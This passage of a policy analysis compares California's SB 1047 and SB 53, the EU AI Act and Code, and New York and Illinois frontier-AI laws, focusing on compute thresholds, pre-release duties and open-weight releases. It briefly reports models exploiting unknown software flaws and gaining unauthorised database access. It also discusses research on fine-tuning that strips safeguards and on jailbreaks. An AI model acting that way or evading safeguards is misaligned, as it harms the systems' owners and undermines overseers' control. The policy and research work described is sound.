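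The objection about smaller models has since grown stronger. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that training methods have historically doubled in efficiency roughly every 16 months. If that continued for four years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 operations to train using only about 1.25 × 10^25, far below California's threshold.

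*Beyond Training* (2026) cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier abilities below a compute threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and giving a model more computing time to answer each question. California and the EU count only the compute used in training, so their totals miss this extra computing time. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can decide how much computing time to use for each answer, long after the developer has calculated the training total.

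The usual reply to Newsom's criticism is that a threshold is only meant to identify models that deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* treats compute as a useful first screen, but not as a complete system of regulation. SB 1047 worked this way, since size determined which developers had to test their models, but the ban on release depended on whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom's choice between regulating by size and regulating by actual risk was therefore partly a false one. A size threshold would still miss small models that are dangerous.

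*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, also defends thresholds as a practical compromise between the danger that justifies scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. It compares them to a threshold in US labour law, which exempts businesses with annual revenue below $500,000 from some record-keeping duties.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, agreed with the group that different AI risks call for different rules about whom to cover. A law on discrimination in hiring can look at how an employer uses a model. A developer publishing weights cannot know who will use the copies or for what, so Newsom's preferred test, which considers where people use a model, would be hardest to apply to models that nobody can recall.

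A direct capability test would answer more of the objection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes defining frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. This definition would cover an efficient model regardless of its compute. But a developer could not be sure when training began whether its model would be covered, because the model would first have to be trained, tested and compared with rivals' models.

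Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53 with the 10^26 threshold. The law's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but leave them to future legislation. In one respect, SB 53 is even less suited to Newsom's concern than SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a system built solely to design proteins would not be covered, whatever its size. SB 1047 would have covered such a system if it was large and expensive enough.

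### Who can change the thresholds

SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its compute thresholds every year from January 2027, with the approval of a new nine-member board. The agency could have lowered the 10^26 figure to cover more efficient models, but it could not have changed the $100 million cost test, which would have risen only with inflation. Models that cost less than that to train would therefore have stayed outside the law, however dangerous they became.

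SB 53 gives officials less power. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but according to the California Assembly committee, amendments replaced that power with a yearly report by the Department of Technology. The first is due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can act on the report's recommendations. The department must favour tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

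Verification is a weak point of the present thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the US had an independent technical way to check companies' reported compute figures. Publishing a model's weights helps only a little, because they show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens.

The Commission can change the EU threshold, add capability tests and revise Annex XIII through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. By April 2026, it was under pressure to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that month, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. An internal list from February had made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but ranked the criteria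 for systemic risk lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

Raising the threshold would spare providers whose models are no longer among the most advanced. It would also remove some open-weight models from the presumption while copies of them were still in circulation. If the threshold were 10^26, for example, Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it, and the Commission would have to designate the model individually to keep it in the category.

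## What developers must do before release

Laws that cover the same model can ask very different things of its developer before launch. Their rules come in four strengths:

- A duty to disclose makes the developer publish or file information, but leaves it free to release the model.
- A duty to assess makes the developer test the model for dangers, whatever the tests find.
- A duty to meet a standard makes the developer hold the model back if the risk is too high. The developer judges this first, and a court or regulator may disagree later.
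- A duty to obtain permission makes the developer wait until an official approves the release.

Food labels are a familiar example of required disclosure, and drug approval of required permission. For a hosted model, requiring permission before release is only a fairly small change from setting a standard, because a developer that misjudged the risk can still switch the model off. The change is much larger for an open-weight model, because people will already have copies by the time an official disagrees with the developer's judgment.

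Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans a general-purpose model that will take 2 × 10^26 operations to train. At $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $224 million, so SB 1047 and SB 53 would cover the model, as would the AI Act if the company offers it in Europe. Before launch, the company's testers find that the model can guide people with no chemistry training through most of the steps to make a nerve agent. Its safeguards block most such requests, but some get through.

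### SB 1047's duties and its release ban

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required developers of the models it covered to take precautions before training began. They would have had to protect each model against theft and misuse, including by highly skilled and well-funded attackers, and be able to shut it down. Attackers can steal a model's weights during training, so security measures that started at launch could come too late.

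Before training, the company would also have had to adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the company's testing procedure, including how the tests accounted for later modifications, and state each requirement precisely enough for an outsider to check compliance. A promise to "test thoroughly" would probably have been too vague. The company would have had to publish the protocol, with any justified redactions, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full version.

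More duties applied before the company used the model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. Letting its own engineers write product code with the model would have been enough to trigger them. The company would have had to:

- assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm;
- record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them;
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place;
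- take reasonable care to ensure that investigators could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to it.

The last of these duties served remedies after the event, which depend on tracing a harm to its source.

Section 22603(c) would then have prohibited the company from using or releasing the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. In the example, the company would have had to decide whether the nerve-agent requests that got past its safeguards left such a risk. The bill did not define "unreasonable". For its separate duties of reasonable care, the bill required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. A court would probably have considered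 the same factors when applying the ban. Comparison with rivals would have protected a company that followed common practice, even if that practice was careless.

Under the bill, developers did not need permission to release a model, but a senior officer had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance, including the outcome of the risk assessment, within 30 days after the model's first use or release. If the company's engineers had used the model for two months before launch, the statement would have been due before the public got the model. If the company had published the weights as soon as testing ended, copies could have circulated for a month before the statement was due. The Attorney General could have asked a court to block an unlawful release, but would have had to learn about it in time, perhaps from an employee.

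### SB 53's frameworks and transparency reports

Under SB 53, the same company must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The text in AGORA lists ten topics for the framework, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its security for unreleased weights, and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The company decides the content of these policies. For example, the framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a "self-described policy commitment" and contrasts it with a duty to hire an auditor.

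SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so its effect depends on what each framework promises. If the framework promises to withhold any model that helps novices make chemical weapons until safeguards block nearly all such requests, releasing the model in the example would break the law. If it promises only that senior managers will consider the test results, the company can release the model once they have done so. A cautious developer that commits to a strict standard therefore has more legal exposure than one that makes vague promises.

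The company can also change its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the law sets no waiting period before the change applies. The company could arguably relax a threshold on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework three weeks later. Its launch documents might reveal the change sooner, because they must summarise its risk assessments under the framework.

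The company must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The company may put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can.

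A frontier developer below the $500 million revenue threshold has to report only the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with the company's website and contact details. Its report does not have to include any assessment of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The Attorney General can therefore act against a company that misdescribes its tests. But developers do not need the state's approval to release a model, and the law gives no official the power to stop a release. SB 53 mostly made an existing voluntary practice a legal duty. According to the law's findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks, but not all developers were reporting consistently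 or in enough detail.

### Article 55 and the Code's test of acceptable risk

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. These include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and protect their models and hardware from attack. The article does not specify how much risk may remain at launch. The Code of Practice sets out a more detailed process for providers that have signed it.

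The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code about systemic risk, requires the company to finalise a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model, and at least two weeks before launch. The company then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The office should have the framework about a week before launch at the latest.

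During training, the company runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing. Before launch, it must complete a full assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, develops scenarios of how each could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It can express these estimates as numbers or as ratings such as "moderate" and "critical".

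Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. For most risks, it does this by defining tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. For chemical weapons, the lowest tier might be explaining textbook chemistry, the next helping a trained chemist, and the next guiding a novice. The model in the example would have reached the novice tier. The company's framework must describe in broad terms the safeguards each tier requires and include at least one tier the model has not reached.

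The decision must also include a safety margin to allow for tests that missed some of what the model can do, improvements in its abilities after testing, and users who get around the safeguards. The developer therefore has to consider what happens if its own assessment is wrong, which nothing in SB 53 requires. This matters most before a release that the developer can't reverse.

If the company judges any of the risks unacceptable, it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company sets its own criteria for this judgment but must justify them to the AI Office. SB 53, by contrast, requires a company only to describe its approach to the public.

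The company also sends the AI Office a model report, which explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did as well as how the company scored it.

The model report is due by launch, but a provider may deliver it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. The provider must then promptly send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding, but the test results and samples can follow. After an open-weight release, copies might circulate for three weeks before officials see the detailed evidence. In either case, release does not require the AI Office's approval.

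### How New York dropped its ban

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a release ban much like SB 1047's. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a serious crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

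When someone misused the model, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Harm from the nerve-agent model could well have met these conditions, because the company's own tests had shown how people might misuse the model.

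The original act also required a developer to adopt and publish a safety protocol before deployment, put safeguards in place, and keep test records that others could use to repeat the tests. It covered smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model if the smaller model's computing cost more than $5 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, lawmakers had reportedly agreed that, when they returned in January, they would pass changes she wanted. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, citing the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that lawmakers introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026 and that Hochul signed them on 27 March.

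The New York State Legislature's amending bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original provisions with a close copy of SB 53. It dropped the release ban, the requirement for repeatable test records, and the coverage of smaller imitation models. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will therefore be a disclosure law instead of the standard-setting law the governor originally signed.

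The new version differs from California's law in a few ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks. New York can therefore tighten its disclosure rules without a new statute, but it probably could not use the power to implement the act to bring back the ban.

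A large frontier developer must register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. To register, it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the office's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years or when those details change. The office does not judge whether any model is safe, so filing does not mean that a model has been approved.

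### Illinois's audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires much the same frameworks and transparency reports. It also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form, which should help researchers compare companies' claims. Illinois has reserved AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so a city such as Chicago could not add its own release ban.

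From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require on-site review and restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026.

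The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it, and the auditor would not have to decide whether its model was too dangerous to release. The audit can also come too late. If the company published its model's weights in February 2028 and the auditor found in December that it had skipped a promised test, the finding could improve the next release, but the company could not recall the weights it had already published.

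Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

### The laws compared

| Law | Strongest duty before release | Who sets the limit on risk? | When officials get the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Meet a standard | The legislature ("unreasonable risk") | Within 30 days after first use or release |
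| SB 53 | Disclose | The developer, if it chooses | By launch, as a public summary |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and mitigate | The article sets no fixed limit | The article sets no launch deadline |
| EU Code of Practice | Meet a standard | The developer, with reasons given to the AI Office | By launch, or up to 15 business days later |
| RAISE Act, as first signed | Meet a standard | The legislature ("unreasonable risk") | No fixed date |
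| RAISE Act, as amended | Disclose | The developer, if it chooses | By launch, as a public summary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclose, with yearly audits from 2028 | The developer, if it chooses | By launch, as a public summary |

None of these laws requires developers to get permission before release, and none imposes a stricter duty for models that cannot be recalled. The three rules that set a standard differ mainly in who decides how much risk is too much. When a legislature sets a general standard, a court can overrule the developer, but the developer gets little guidance in advance. Under the Code, the developer writes more precise criteria itself, but has an interest in setting them at a level its next model can meet.

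An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a process for the federal government to review new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins, but participation is so far voluntary for developers.

The Governor of California's November 2026 recommendations would go beyond disclosure and have the state set mandatory standards. They would also let the state cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors, which could restrict developers before there was any new model to release.

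### Early evidence on compliance

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but official records will at first show little about whether companies comply. Companies must publish their frameworks and transparency reports, but the law doesn't require any agency to check these before a model is released. Companies also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports from 2027, which will contain anonymised information about incidents but won't assess individual companies' frameworks.

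European officials receive much more detail, but the public sees only summaries of frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026. New York's registration deadline is 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration and that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. Illinois's first audits are more than a year away.

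*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, appeared ten months after the law took effect. It treats some basic questions as still open, including how detailed a framework should be, and finds that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Until the state settles these questions, a reviewer can more easily check whether a company has published a framework than whether the framework is good enough.

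California has begun to set rules for those who review AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. An executive order directed state agencies to speed up work on both.

The EU has a similar shortage of expertise. When the Code appeared in July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and they warned that the EU's compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

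*Trust but Verify* also reports that, in the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents don't show that any developer broke the law, because a company can publish an honest framework, follow it and still release a model that causes harm. A good compliance record under a disclosure law is therefore weak evidence that a company's models are safe.

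### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of disclosure argue that legislatures don't yet know what standard to set. *Trust but Verify* notes that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Officials can compare the companies' disclosures to learn which tests give useful warnings. The American Enterprise Institute adds that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments.

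The nerve-agent example shows how hard it would be to write a numerical standard. Suppose a law required safeguards to block 99% of dangerous requests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

A developer that hosts its model could watch for repeated attempts and close the account after five, which would reduce the chance that any attempt succeeds to about 5%. The developer of an open-weight model could do neither, so the same 99% standard would give much less protection. A legislature that wrote that standard into law now might burden hosted services while doing little about models that nobody can recall.

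The case for learning from disclosure assumes that developers can act on what they learn. Suppose a company publishes its transparency report when it launches a model, and a few hours later an outside chemist notices that the tests missed an obvious route to a nerve agent. If the company hosts the model, it can add a safeguard or suspend the service that day. If it has published the weights, the discovery may help it improve its next model, but it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

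A standard like SB 1047's would have given a company a legal reason to delay a doubtful release and its employees a clear violation to report, but it would not have guaranteed an outside check before launch. Only a rule requiring official permission for release would ensure that someone outside the company reviewed the evidence first. Officials would need enough expertise to judge that evidence, and their mistakes or delays could keep useful models from the public.

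SB 53 requires developers to publish transparency reports "before, or concurrently with" release, and the same deadline applies to a hosted service and to weights that anyone can download. A smaller change would be to keep this deadline for hosted models but make developers publish the reports several weeks before releasing any weights. Outsiders could then challenge the tests while the developer still held the only copy. *Trust but Verify* expects many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing its deployment, and it argues that SB 53 should not be the last step.

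## How the laws treat models whose weights anyone can download

Nobody can take back published weights, so a legislature might require more of a developer before an open release than before a hosted one. It might also require less, because researchers and small companies benefit from models they can download and change. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions both stricter testing before release and exemptions from duties such as reporting. The EU chose an exemption, but only for less capable open models. SB 1047 would have made developers consider what others might do to their models. SB 53 has no special rule for open-weight models.

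### The EU's open-source exemption

Article 53 of the AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, which officials can request. It must give information to companies that build products on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

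Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties if the provider meets two conditions:

- It releases the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it.
- It publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and how to use it.

Article 54 also exempts providers outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. *Recital 104* explains that the copyright duties remain because publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal much about its training data.

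In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models can contribute to research and economic growth, and that their providers have already made them highly transparent. The second reason is only partly convincing, because anyone can test a published model, but nobody can tell from the weights which tests the provider ran before release or whether it found anything worrying. The exemption therefore leaves officials with less documentation for a model that nobody can recall than for a hosted model of the same ability.

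The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. The provider must then supply all the documentation and also meet Article 55's requirements for evaluations and safeguards. According to Recital 104, a model's transparency and open-source licence are not "a sufficient reason" to excuse its provider from these duties. The limit of the exemption therefore depends on what the model can do, not on whether anyone can recall it. The recital contains no claim that open release makes a capable model more dangerous.

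That limit also moves, because the Commission does not tie the category of most advanced models to a fixed level of capability. The provider of an open model several months behind the leaders could argue that the model no longer belongs in the category, although a high compute figure would weaken that argument. If the argument succeeded, the provider could claim the exemption for a model as dangerous as the previous year's leader, only because other models had improved.

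### Which licences qualify

Many models that people call open would not qualify. The Commission's non-binding guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid passing on copies, or require a separate licence once a product has a certain number of users. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models have restrictive licences. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI also attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

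The provider must not make money from access to the model. It loses the exemption if it charges commercial users, or if the model works only with paid support. It also loses the exemption if it collects users' personal data, unless it needs the data strictly for security. It may still sell optional services.

These conditions have little to do with whether a model can be recalled. A provider that publishes weights for research use only must supply the full documentation, while one that publishes them under a fully open licence can supply less, even though people can copy the file just as easily in both cases.

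The guidelines allow some safety measures. A provider can verify the identity of people who download the model, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country. Its licence can also prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. Neither measure would do much to stop a determined attacker. The licence must let people redistribute the model, so a verified user could lawfully post it on a site that doesn't verify users. A terrorist is also unlikely to obey the licence's restrictions. A breach could still give the provider grounds to ask a hosting site to remove an altered copy. Bengio and colleagues consider such removals a significant barrier to many casual users, though not to motivated ones.

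### Recital 112 and planned open releases

*Recital 112* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains the two-week deadline for providers to notify the Commission. Early notice helps the AI Office prepare for new models and start talking to their providers. The recital calls this information "especially important" when a provider plans an open-source release, because measures needed to comply with the Act may be "more difficult to implement" afterwards.

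This recital is where the AI Act most directly considers whether a model can be recalled. It treats early notice of an open model as more important than early notice of a closed model with identical abilities, because the open model's provider is about to lose control of the copies. This reasoning does not depend on how much harm a model might cause or whether anyone could repair that harm.

An open release makes some of the duties in Article 55 harder to carry out. The provider can still evaluate its own copy of the model, but it cannot fix anyone else's. Protecting the weights from theft no longer serves much purpose. The provider also has more trouble tracking serious incidents because it cannot see what users ask the model to do. Yet the guidelines call for providers to keep assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including while other people are using it.

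The recital's practical effect is modest. A training run of 2 × 10^25 operations on 10,000 H100 chips would take about 46 days. If the provider gives notice within two weeks of starting, officials should have at least a month's warning before training ends, whether the model will be hosted or released for download.

The guidelines list two main items for the notice, the estimated compute and how the provider calculated it. They do not list the provider's release plans. Officials could therefore receive a complete notice without learning that the provider intends to publish the weights, which is the situation the recital emphasizes most. They could ask about release plans, since the AI Office encourages informal contact during training. But the recital does not create a waiting period, and it does not affect open models outside the systemic-risk category.

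### Responsibility for altered copies in the EU

When a developer uploads its model to a public repository, the Commission regards the developer, not the company that runs the repository, as the provider. Someone who later modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

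For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, the figure would be:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations

If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original training used, the figure for a model with systemic risk is a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. A modifier who uses more compute than the applicable figure must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level.

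The Commission justifies the one-third test by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that providers can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should include them in their own assessments. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so the person who does it would rarely become a provider under the test. The original provider has no control over the altered copy, so its best chance to prevent such misuse is before release.

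The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could treat a dangerous modification as significant even if it falls below that figure. A later AI Office Q&A suggests some flexibility. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, responsibility may shift depending on how much the model is modified and who has operational control of the resulting system.

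Responsibility can also shift without any modification to the model. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution and use, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider instead. That company would then have to manage the risks of a model it did not train, with no control over copies elsewhere.

### Derivatives under SB 1047

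SB 1047 had no exemption for open-weight models. Instead, it extended several of a developer's duties to "covered model derivatives". The final text passed by the California Legislature listed four kinds:

- unmodified copies of a covered model;
- copies that someone had modified after training by means other than fine-tuning;
- certain fine-tuned copies;
- copies that someone had combined with other software.

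The tests in a developer's written protocol had to cover derivatives as well as the original model. They had to account for later modifications, including fine-tuning, adding tools and removing safeguards. The protocol also had to consider whether someone could use the model to modify a model or create another covered model. The duty of reasonable care before release and the release ban also applied to derivatives.

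In the earlier example of a company whose model can guide novices through most of the steps to make a nerve agent, these rules might have led to different decisions for the two kinds of release. If the company had hosted the model, a court might have accepted that its safeguards and account checks reduced the risk enough. If it had published the weights, it would have had to consider what the model could do once a stranger removed those safeguards.

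The duties to protect derivatives from unauthorised access and to be able to shut them down applied only to copies the developer controlled. For copies that others controlled, the bill therefore relied mainly on what the developer did before release. Its rules on derivatives came closer than anything in the AI Act or SB 53 to a law based on recallability, though the bill did not mention the concept.

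### Who would have answered for cheap fine-tuning

Anyone who fine-tuned a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. For fine-tuning that fell short of these thresholds, the bill's text differs from its supporters' description.

In *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter's account of the near-final bill, the blogger thezvi wrote that the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned version if the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost. But the final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the cost of fine-tuning "exceeds" $10 million.

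| Fine-tuning | Final text | Supporters' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 × 10^25 operations, over $10 million | New covered model; the fine-tuner is the developer | Same |
| Fewer operations, over $10 million | Derivative of the original model | Same |
| $10 million or less | Apparently not a derivative | Derivative; the original developer remains responsible |

At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million would pay for about 9 × 10^24 operations. Removing a model's safeguards, the kind of modification that most threatens an open-weight model, would take far less, so the two readings treat it differently. On the literal reading, the original developer would have had to consider an $11 million modification as a derivative, but not a $10,000 one.

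If Newsom had not vetoed the bill, a court could have avoided this odd result in several ways. The duty to describe how tests assessed later modifications applied however little a modification cost. The release ban also covered harm that the original model "materially enabled", and a court might have decided that the original model enabled whatever a cheaply altered copy did. The supporters' reading fits the bill's purpose better than the literal reading does, but fits its words less well.

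### SB 53's definition of "deploy"

SB 53 treats hosted and open-weight releases alike because its definition of "deploy" covers both. Under the codified text in Counsel Stack, a legal database, a developer deploys a model when it gives outsiders access for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A hosted service meets this definition because customers can use the model, while an open-weight release allows all four activities.

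The definition excludes access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer could send the weights to an outside laboratory for several months of testing without first publishing its transparency report. This makes it easier to test a model carefully before an open release, but the law does not require such testing.

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's category of derivatives. Its 10^26-operation threshold for becoming a frontier developer appears to count only the computing a person does themselves. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model with a thousandth of that amount would probably not qualify, even though the altered model's total compute includes the original training. A frontier developer must publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version of its model, but if someone else makes and shares the modified version, probably nobody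 has to report on it.

The original developer may still have to consider modified versions of its model beforehand. Catastrophic risk includes foreseeable harm to which a developer's deployment materially contributes, and deployment includes making a model available for modification. A large developer that publishes weights would find it hard to argue that the removal of safeguards was unforeseeable. But AGORA's copy of the law doesn't require developers to test modified versions, so how thoroughly a developer considers them depends on its own framework. The framework must also cover the security of model weights, but only "unreleased" ones.

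| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties for open models? | Yes, below systemic risk | No | No |
| Must tests consider later modifications? | Article 55 does not mention them | Yes, expressly | Not expressly |
| When does a modifier take on a developer's duties? | Above about a third of the original compute | At 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Probably only above 10^26 operations of its own |
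| Longer wait before an open release? | No | No | No |

### How well built-in safeguards last

The need for stricter legal rules on open releases depends partly on whether developers can build safeguards that last. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot screen its users or their requests, so any lasting protection has to be part of the model itself.

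The 2026 evidence on defences against malicious fine-tuning is mostly discouraging. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) sorted fifteen such defences into groups, tested six of them, and found that they weakened as an attacker trained the model for longer. The attacker can decide how much training to do after the developer has chosen a defence and released the model.

CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reported on a pilot test of whether leading models would help terrorists. The results were poor overall, and the testers found almost no guardrails on open-weight models that people had altered to remove them.

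Researchers have not yet agreed how to measure such defences. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering because earlier studies had used different attacks and measures, which made their results hard to compare. A law that required "tamper-resistant" safeguards would therefore be hard to enforce at present. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds it unclear whether developers can make models resistant enough to tampering to meaningfully hinder misuse.

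Developers can test what happens when the safeguards fail. That study found only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025, whose developer had reported testing deliberately harmful fine-tuning beforehand. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. OpenAI's work suggests that the tests SB 1047 would have required are practical. It also shows another way to justify an open release, by establishing that the model would not be very dangerous even without its safeguards.

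*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a middle way between banning open releases and leaving them unregulated. It notes that users can still jailbreak even heavily protected closed models, and it describes lasting safeguards for open-weight models as promising but at an early stage.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can instead try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering hazardous text out of the data used for a model's initial training. They cite earlier research that found fine-tuning rarely removes a model's underlying abilities, so further training can quickly bring them back. Filtering avoids this problem if it keeps the model from learning the material at all.

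Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times more effective than defences added after training at preventing harmful fine-tuning, though it may also reduce useful abilities. Its protection is also limited because someone who already has the missing information can give it to the model. Filtering still suits open-weight models because it doesn't depend on the developer monitoring anyone after release.

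Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company announced the restrictions while preparing to publish the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that removing cyberattack material from training lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

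Filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model scored almost two and a half times as high as its predecessor, so progress between the two versions raised the score far more than filtering lowered it. One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skills, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Filtering might work better for knowledge that is easier to separate from ordinary uses, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous.

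None of the three laws would have required Moonshot to filter its data. SB 1047 came closest, because a developer that could not make its safeguards last might have had to remove the dangerous ability before publishing the model.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

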